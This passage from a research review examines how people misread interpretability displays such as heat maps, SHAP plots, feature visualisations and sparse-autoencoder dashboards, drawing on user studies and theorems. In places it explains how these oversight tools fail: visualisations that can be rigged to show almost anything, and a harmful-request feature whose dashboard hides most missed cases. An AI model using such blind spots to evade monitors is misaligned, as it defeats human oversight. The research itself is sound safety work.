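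If the AI's answer is the main thing that misleads clinicians, withholding it may work better than explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding with 259 clinicians who were choosing treatments for acute respiratory failure. Those who saw inaccurate predictions chose correctly 50 per cent of the time, significantly less often than clinicians without AI. When the software withheld the inaccurate predictions, accuracy recovered to 55 per cent, but clinicians also missed more conditions that needed treatment. In practice, nobody would know in advance which predictions were wrong, so the software would have to withhold them based on an estimate of their uncertainty.

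### Where heat maps helped

The best evidence in favour of heat maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They ran two randomised experiments in which everyone received the same AI score and half also received a heat map. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images:

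| Group | Score alone | Score with heat map | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 (3.3 to 12.0) |
| Radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) |

Neither group took longer with the maps. Both gains are significant, and the comparison with the score alone means that the maps caused them.

The two groups improved in different ways. Factory workers with maps accepted more of the AI's correct answers than those without, and also overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9 per cent compared with 86.4). Radiologists with maps also accepted more correct answers (82.1 per cent compared with 72.4), but they overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8 per cent compared with 57.7). If the maps simply made radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, the results would show the same pattern, and accuracy would rise as long as the AI was usually right. Senoner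 and colleagues' accuracy figures for the AI imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 50 X-rays, so the drop in overruling rests on few images and could be due to chance, though it is still a poor sign for using the maps to expose the AI's mistakes.

The factory's maps were also easier to check. They marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look at the red spot and see whether a component was missing. A worker who took the red to mean that something was wrong there was usually right. A radiologist who looks under a red patch may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and the colour is no evidence of which it is. The factory's AI was also more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent compared with 82.2 per cent for the one that read X-rays, so the experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered.

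## Feature-importance plots read by data scientists

Clinicians who read heat maps usually know more about medicine than about machine learning. Data scientists build models, so they are a better test of whether technical training protects people from misreading a picture. Many of their models work on tables in which each row is a person and each column is an input, such as age or education. They use software-generated charts to see how much each input matters.

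### What the two displays show

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two such displays. One comes from a generalised additive model, which computes a separate score from each input and adds the scores up. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year,

log-odds = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …,

where b is a constant called the intercept, and training shapes each curve f. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so zero means even odds and each increase of about 0.69 doubles them. A plot of f₁ against age is a piece of the model itself, and someone with all the curves could work out any prediction by hand.

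The other display comes from SHAP, software that computes scores after a model is built, for models whose predictions can't be split so neatly into a contribution from each input. A Shapley value is one input's share of the difference between a particular prediction and the model's average prediction. To calculate it, you reveal the inputs to the model one at a time in every possible order, note how much the expected prediction changes when this input is revealed, and average the changes.

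Suppose a model gives the average person a 24 per cent chance of a high income. For one woman, it predicts 30 per cent from her age alone, 40 per cent from her education alone, and 60 per cent from both. Her age adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Her education adds 16 or 30, so its Shapley value is 23. The two values add up to the 36 points between 24 and 60.

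The credit for her age therefore also depends on her education. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a doctor may wrongly assume that similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age. In an additive model, by contrast, people of the same age get the same score for it. SHAP values also depend on what the software substitutes for an input it has not yet revealed, such as a fixed reference value or values drawn from other people's records. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight versions that differ in this choice.

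Both tools also draw a bar chart that ranks the inputs. According to *Summarize with Caution* (2022), they average the size of each input's score across all people, ignoring whether the score is positive or negative. A long bar shows that an input moves predictions a lot, but not in which direction.

### Eleven sessions with planted faults

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what usually goes wrong when they build models. Six problems came up, which the researchers built into a practical session using data from the 1994 US census. They then watched 11 data scientists explore the data, a trained model and one of the tools, and answer ten questions. Six used the additive model's plots, five used SHAP, and all had a printed tutorial.

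| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | One type of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education in two different columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four bands | 3 of 11 |
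| Too little to debug from | A request to improve the model based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as a detection. The two problems that most participants noticed could be recognised from general experience, without finding anything odd in a plot. The 11 participants made only 11 of a possible 44 detections of the four faults in the data itself, but they rated their confidence that they understood the displays at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

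The planted spike at age 38 is the clearest case. It imitates a fault that can occur when data scientists fill gaps in a table with the column's average, as they often do. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people includes 30 who are 38 years old, 10 of them high earners. Someone then changes the ages of 25 high earners from other age groups to 38. The table now lists 55 people as 38, and 35 of them are high earners. The share of high earners at that age has risen from 33 to 64 per cent, and the log-odds from −0.69 to 0.56, while little has changed at 37 or 39.

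A model trained on this table gives 38-year-olds a much higher chance of a high income, so its age curve spikes sharply at 38. The spike accurately shows what the model predicts, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about people's incomes. One participant made this mistake: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" with a confidence of 7 out of 7. That check used the same faulty table, so it was very unlikely to reveal the error.

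A lone spike on a fairly smooth curve is a good candidate for Elby's compelling visual attribute, though nobody tracked the participants' eyes. It should have been the easiest fault to catch. The count of 4 in 11 doesn't show how many people overlooked the spike and how many saw it but explained it away, but the two quoted participants had clearly looked at the age plot and accepted it. Noticing the most striking part of a picture is evidently not enough if the reader then finds a plausible explanation for it, such as people in their late thirties earning good salaries.

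### A survey with scrambled plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the normal plots, and the others saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

The survey asked everyone what the axes of the plots represented. In each plot, one axis shows the score that an input contributes, and its title is simply "Score" or "SHAP value". The researchers sorted the answers as follows:

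| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One input's curve | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The row of repeated titles is weak evidence, because someone in a hurry might write "SHAP value" while knowing what it means. The wrong answers are more worrying. The respondents who gave them often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data, although they had access to a tutorial. Someone who read the age curve this way would think its height at 38 was the income of 38-year-olds.

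People who used the additive model's plots answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and found the work less demanding. This could be because an additive model's curves are simpler, but the two tools also drew their charts differently. In the earlier sessions, one participant asked about a SHAP chart, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

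Scrambling the plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but it did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model ready, but some of them relied more on its accuracy figures than on the plots, so the rating does not measure misreading alone. One respondent who saw scrambled plots made up a story to fit them, in which college education, a private-sector job, marriage and race together indicated a high income.

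More experienced people read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), accounting for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation, respectively. Some respondents did not fit this pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience, who was shown scrambled plots, saw no warning signs.

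### Trust in a public, visual tool

Some of the trust had nothing to do with what the plots showed. Three participants treated a fact about the tool as evidence about the particular model. One, in the observed sessions, said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that a popular tool must show them for a purpose. A third, who had never used a tool that visualized a model, called this one "very transparent, and that makes me trust it more".

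Software's popularity is some evidence that it does what its makers intended, but not evidence of whether a tenth of the high earners in a table have the wrong age. Two of the 11 participants went to the other extreme and largely gave up on their tool, one of them after realising how easy it was to misinterpret SHAP's scores.

### Stopping at a good enough answer

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested why trained people read these plots so superficially. They started from bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. They randomly divided 119 machine learning practitioners among five setups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the census data and the model. One group had to write or find code for any explanations it wanted, while the others had static plots or an interactive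 tool.

| Setup | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 59% |
| Additive model, static plots | 24 | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP, static plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Additive model, interactive | 22 | 3.3 | 41% |
| SHAP, interactive | 23 | 4.6 | 42% |

All four groups with tools were significantly faster and less accurate. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 per cent, and people with the tools scored only slightly higher. But they were probably not guessing, because the researchers had written some of the wrong options to be tempting.

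One question showed the scores behind a single prediction and asked what the prediction was. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive scores outweighed the negative ones. A tempting wrong answer was a low income "because the intercept has a significant negative influence". The intercept is the same for everybody, but it stood out on the chart. Kaur and colleagues report that people with tools often chose wrong answers like this, which fits Elby's idea that readers build on whatever catches the eye first.

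It is less certain that the pictures themselves caused the harm. People without ready-made explanations read more documentation and wrote more code, so they may have done better simply because they had to work with the data for longer. Their times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a finished chart encourages trained people to stop early, but it cannot separate the effect of the chart's appearance from that of having less work to do.

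Kaur and colleagues had expected interactive features to make people think more carefully, but participants found them tiring and needed more hints than with static plots. Participants who had spent more hours with such tools were less likely to pick the visually tempting wrong answers, but experience explained only about 9 per cent of the variation. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have read a plot correctly.

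### Other data scientists, and professional reviewers

The result at age 38 did not recur when Baghele (2021) repeated the sessions with ten data scientists at the bank ING for a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. The data came from credit reports, and the planted spike was at an average credit account age of 78 months. Nine of the ten noticed it, and none said that a tool's popularity made them trust it. They rated the model's readiness for use at only 2.85 out of 7 on average.

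The difference from 4 in 11 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. People at a bank may have been more suspicious of credit data, and it is harder to invent a reason why 78 months should be special than why 38-year-olds should earn well. One participant noticed the jump and asked "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" but still gave the explanation full marks for reasonableness. Only one of the ten noticed the duplicate categories, the same number as in the original sessions.

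Expertise can also lead to the opposite mistake, distrusting an accurate plot. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. Novices tended to accept the plots as the truth, while experts skimmed them and often preferred to write their own code. Several experts saw signs of faults in the data or the model and blamed SHAP for them. Only two correctly distinguished the tool from the faults it had exposed. Someone who blamed the tool for the spike at 38 would be dismissing an accurate warning.

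On a test afterwards, the novices scored 80.9 per cent and the experts 74.2 per cent, a difference well within chance for groups this small. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers separated novices from experts mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test, so auditors with decades of experience might behave differently.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested conditions closer to professional oversight. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations based on Shapley values and some without. The explanations consistently made participants more confident, but none of the eight versions made their decisions more accurate. The display combined a bar chart with written reasons, so the words may have raised confidence as much as the picture did.

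Lower trust in a model can be a good sign. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six displays, including two kinds of SHAP chart, using loan recommendations from biased models. The better people understood a display, the less they trusted the model.

Training in machine learning seems to reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. Most of the evidence comes from sessions of about an hour or less, and many participants in the 2020 study were only moderately familiar with their tool, so longer practice might help more than these studies suggest. The tables also contained features with everyday meanings, such as age, so readers could ask whether a jump at 38 made sense. Someone inspecting a unit inside a language model has no such meaning to check against.

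### Telling readers what a plot cannot answer

Adding more charts may not correct a misreading that has already formed. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about SHAP and two other explanations of a credit decision. The participants mostly understood what the charts showed. But when they wanted to know something that wasn't in a chart, they often made up an answer based on the chart's appearance, for example by treating the shape of a curve as a measure of an input's importance. Further explanations from a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot did not reliably change their minds.

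Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond the chart, explains why, and supplies an explanation that can answer it. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that a chart did not support. It was designed for members of the public affected by a decision and has not been tested with data scientists. It also corrects misreadings of the chart, not faults in the underlying data table, which a data scientist could miss even after reading the age curve correctly.

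## Feature visualisations of single units

A unit in the middle of an image network activates more strongly for some pictures than for others, and nobody gives it a label during training. To find out what activates the unit, researchers often generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, called a feature visualisation. If the image shows fur with a pair of eyes in it, a viewer will readily conclude that the unit recognises dogs.

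Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version of the method that most later experiments have tested, building on an idea from 2009. They applied it to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. Google Research's announcement of the work, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the images as showing what every neuron in the network "detects". This is a much stronger claim than saying that the images show what activates each neuron most.

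### Climbing towards a strong response

A saliency heat map uses gradients to colour the pixels of an existing photograph. Activation maximisation, the method behind feature visualisations, uses them to change the pixels. The software starts from random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation at each pixel. It then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the calculation on the new image. One step is

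new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x,

where x is the image, a is the activation and η is a small step size. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their images. They usually treated a whole channel as the unit, so that a stands for the average activation across the channel's grid.

This procedure alone rarely produces anything recognisable. It tends to end in a fine, noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but looks like no photograph. Researchers therefore add a penalty for unnatural images, and the software looks for the image that maximises

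a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, for example by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 50 and a penalty score of 40, while a furry one has 30 and 5. With λ = 0, the noise wins by 50 to 30. With λ = 1, the fur wins by 25 to 10. The unit is the same in both cases, but the designer's choice of λ has changed the picture. Olah and colleagues got a similar effect by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image slightly before each step, which suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position.

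If the penalty is weak, the images have little to do with the photographs a network normally processes. A strong penalty makes them realistic, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the penalty. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases, and proposes a replacement. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied feature visualisation to vision transformers, a newer design that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens.

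### One picture for a unit with two meanings

Even a perfect visualisation can suggest too narrow a meaning. Imagine a unit that responds to both cat faces and car bodies, with activation

a = 10p + 9q,

where p is the share of the image covered by cat faces and q the share covered by cars. An image full of cats gives 10, an image full of cars gives 9, and an even mixture gives 9.5. The software will therefore produce nothing but cats. An overseer who sees the result will probably call this a cat unit and expect it to ignore cars, although a car can raise it to 90 per cent of its maximum. If the network mostly processes street scenes, nearly all of the unit's strong activations could come from cars. The picture correctly shows the unit's maximum, and the misreading is to take that maximum for a full description.

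Olah and colleagues found a similar unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. They discovered such cases by creating several images at once and rewarding the software for making them different from one another.

In another case, the first image of a unit with only one meaning was misleading. It showed two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A more varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

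The eyes are a good candidate for Elby's compelling visual attribute, and it was wrong to take them literally as evidence of a dog's head. Generating more varied images does not always fix this. Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the images to differ can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes. The most striking part of the picture may then have nothing to do with the unit.

### Choosing between two photographs

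Researchers spent years making these images look better before anyone measured whether they help people. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on units in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would activate the channel strongly.

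Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations as examples, and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing without examples. But they reached 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with feature visualisations.

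A second experiment found no significant difference between ten experts in neural networks and 13 people without that background. The groups were small, but there was no sign that expertise makes the images much easier to read. Publications often print just one image per unit. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they answered correctly 64 per cent of the time with a visualisation and 73 per cent with a photograph.

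A defender of the method could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to know how a network handles natural images. They also found that the visualisations nearly always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the most strongly activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped the software early, once activation matched the level for those photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Recognisable shapes appeared only at activations far above any that real photographs produced.

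### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that visualisations have an advantage over photographs because they separate what causes an activation from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Most photographs of a dog's eye also contain the rest of its face, so they cannot easily show whether a unit needs the eye or the rest of the face, whereas a computed image could show the eye alone.

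Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

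The main analysis covered 50 online workers for each type of display. Two of the researchers who had designed the experiment also took the test, to show how well a committed expert could do:

| Examples shown | Online workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
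| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent accuracy for the workers with visualisations.) The workers did significantly worse without examples, but the four kinds of example did not differ significantly from one another. The visualisations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, but their supposed advantage over photographs did not appear. A person with no examples could have scored 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible.

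These averages could hide a few units whose pictures misled everyone. Only one unit's score was clearly below chance. That low score may have come from the photographs in the test, since most units' scores differed little between displays.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much the workers agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.33 among workers who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no examples and only 0.14 among those who saw visualisations. If the visualisations had a striking feature that suggested the same wrong meaning to everyone, people should have made the same mistakes and agreed more. Instead, different people seem to have seen different things in them. In Elby's classes, by contrast, the students who made a single mistake mostly made the same one.

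The test's fixed-size square may cover only part of what a unit responds to, or cover something else as well. This makes the task harder with any display and could hide a small advantage of one display over the others.

### Newer and larger models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks and found none with units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For 767 units, more than 1,900 online workers chose between two photographs, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. They chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often for every network when the examples were visualisations.

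The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Instead of the photographs that activated a unit most and least, they used ones from around the 99th percentile and the matching low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were visualisations, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs probably activated the units for the same reason as the most extreme ones. What people had learned from the pictures seems to have applied mainly to the photographs that activated a unit most and least.

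An overseer could in principle test each picture on people before relying on it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that doing this for the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

Even the scores on the easier task may overstate how well people understand a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. Participants' scores should have dropped to 50 per cent, but they were 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. Participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. For instance, they could work out that a unit does not respond to corn and choose correctly without knowing what it does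 respond to.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that did not allow this shortcut. They studied six vision transformers: two trained on labelled photographs and four foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features that should each represent only one. For each feature, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Others described it in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people.

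| Model | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Labelled photographs, larger | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they meant. Their descriptions also ranked second to last for how well they matched the photographs. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing a false belief, because people who disagree about what a feature means cannot all be right.

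This is still weak evidence against feature visualisations in particular. Everyone saw all three displays together, so the photographs or the heat maps could have caused the confidence. The highest and lowest confidence scores also differ by only 0.3 points. Another AI model judged how well the descriptions matched the photographs, because there was no direct way to check them against the features. Even for DINOv2, people located features well above chance.

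### Different routes through the network

People may struggle with these images partly because the network processes them in an unusual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using an unaltered copy of GoogLeNet. They used the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category such as "cat". If the visualisation of the cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in the earlier layers as those photographs do.

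They measured the similarity of activations with rank correlations and rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (v − d) / (s − d).

Here v is the correlation between a category's visualisation and photographs of that category, s is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and d is the correlation between photographs of different categories. For the cat category, a similarity of 1 means the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of a cat, and 0 means it processes it no more like a cat photograph than it would a photograph of a pizza. For example, if s is 0.60, d is 0.40 and v is 0.42, the similarity is only 0.1.

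The similarity was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. A mismatch in only the earliest layers would not matter much, since those layers respond to edges and colours, and a drawing of a cat can have different edges from a photograph.

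Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a little stronger than their evidence, because the check covered one network and the units of its last layer, whereas the experiments on people mostly used units in the middle layers. The network could also reach the same cat-related units by two routes, in which case the picture would be right about which units it reaches but wrong about how it reaches them. That error would still matter to an overseer who wants to know how the network arrives at "cat".

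They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor cannot safely rely on the visualisations.

### What a maximum cannot reveal

Better software would not remove every difficulty, because a viewer who knows a function's maximum still knows little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for an ideal case in which the viewer receives perfect visualisations. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The viewer may also know what kind of function f is, and must predict f(x) for a new image x.

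One strategy always works to some extent. A viewer who guesses the midpoint between the two activations for every image is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any strategy and any f, another function of the same kind has the same two images and activations, but the strategy is wrong about it by at least this much on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to fit data and for functions that only increase. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

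The difficulty already arises with an image of two pixels. Take the functions

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The functions f and g are both lowest, at 0, when the two pixels are black, and highest, at 1, when both are white, so their feature visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Someone who has seen only the extremes cannot tell which of the two functions is inside the network.

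Guarantees exist only for very simple cases, such as a straight-line function of a single number. A viewer who knows that the activation can change only slowly between similar images can also tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues add that showing the five or ten most strongly activating photographs would not solve the problem, since two functions can share those photographs and still differ on other images.

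These are worst-case results, because they require the rule to work for every function of a given kind and on every possible image, including static that no camera would produce. Training may produce units that are much better behaved than the worst case, and the viewer may have other evidence about them. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, which an auditor might want, but visualisations could still provide useful hints, consistent with the modest benefits that Borowski and Zimmermann measured.

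### Hints, hypotheses and false beliefs

Defenders of feature visualisation mostly claim only that it provides hints. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and presented it as one tool among several. Their work on the fur unit is a good model of how to use the method. They formed a hypothesis from one image, revised it after seeing more, and then checked it against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the images for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combining them with other methods.

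The two sides therefore disagree less about how the pictures should be used than about how people do use them. Leavitt and Morcos, whom Geirhos and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that such images encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour and that the unit has a clearly defined function. Captioning a picture with what a neuron "detects" encourages the same assumptions.

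Computed images may be no better than photographs as a source of hypotheses, since photographs did at least as well in the experiments that compared the two directly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a practical reason to prefer computed images: searching a large collection of photographs for every unit takes more computing, and the collection may lack the informative ones. The experiments did not measure how many correct hypotheses researchers formed with each method, so the defence of computed images as a source of hypotheses remains plausible but untested.

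In most of the experiments, people who saw the visualisations did slightly better than those who saw nothing, which suggests that the visualisations did not regularly give them false beliefs. But choosing between two photographs is a poor test for such beliefs. Suppose one person thinks that the fur unit responds to dogs' heads and another correctly thinks that it responds to fur. If they are shown a photograph of a dog and one of an empty sky, both will choose the dog and count as having understood the unit. Their answers would differ only for something like the spoon.

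Researchers could test for the false belief directly by showing one group a single visualisation of the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, a second group a varied set of photographs, and a third group nothing. Everyone would then predict the unit's response to a car and say how sure they were. If the first group were more confident than the third that the unit would ignore the car, the visualisation would have misled them.

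## Activation dashboards with top examples and labels

An activation dashboard is a page about one unit or feature. It usually shows texts that made the feature fire, with the relevant words highlighted and a short label on top. The texts are real, so dashboards avoid one weakness of feature visualisations, which activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. But software picks the texts from thousands of candidates, usually choosing those that activate the feature most strongly, and another AI model usually writes the label. Researchers use dashboards to find out what a model represents, and some auditors use them to look for signs of misbehaviour.

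### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A page about a single unit of a language model often has no clear subject, because the unit responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, a particular mixture of many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe its two steps as

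f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here x is the list of a model's activations for one token at one layer, f is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from f. W₁ and W₂ are tables of trained weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than 1 per cent are active at a time.

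Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features. In the standard version, it minimises

(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose x is (2, 2) and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two can rebuild x with an activation of 2 each, for a sum of 4. The third can do it alone with an activation of about 2.8, so the penalty favours it. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept, but the formula contains nothing about concepts. It rewards only short and accurate descriptions of activations.

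### A page about coffee

Neuronpedia, a public website, has dashboards for the features of many open models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used it to study Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The autoencoders they used have 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, more than a million in all, which is too many to label by hand.

OpenAI's model o4-mini labeled feature 9463 in layer 18 "mentions of coffee and related terms" after reading texts on which the feature fired. Under a label like this, a dashboard lists example texts and shades each token by how strongly the feature fired on it. Dashboards commonly add a histogram of these strengths and the feature's density, the share of all tokens on which it fires.

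Ronge and colleagues tested the coffee feature on a passage about a busy café. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" but missed some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "crema". It also fired on German and Japanese translations of the passage. Someone who read the label and expected the feature to fire on text about coffee would mostly have been right.

### Twenty examples out of ten thousand

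Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a large collection of texts, and its dashboard shows the 20 strongest cases. The reader sees

20 / 10,000 = 0.2 per cent

of the cases, all from the top of the range. If the 500 strongest cases are about coffee and the other 9,500 are about something else, all 20 examples will be about coffee. A random sample of 20 would contain one coffee example on average. The picture of the image unit that responded to both cats and cars was incomplete in the same way.

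A reader who wants to rely on a label needs to know two things about the feature:

- **Precision:** when the feature fires, how often is the concept present?
- **Sensitivity:** when the concept is present, how often does the feature fire?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a feature for harmful requests. Imagine that an overseer runs it on a million messages, with these results:

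| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Other message | 10 | 998,990 | 999,000 |

The precision is 190/200, or 95 per cent, but the sensitivity is 190/1,000, or 19 per cent. The dashboard would look excellent because its examples come only from the 200 messages in the "fires" column and could never include any of the 810 missed requests. An overseer who assumed that all other messages were harmless would let most harmful requests through.

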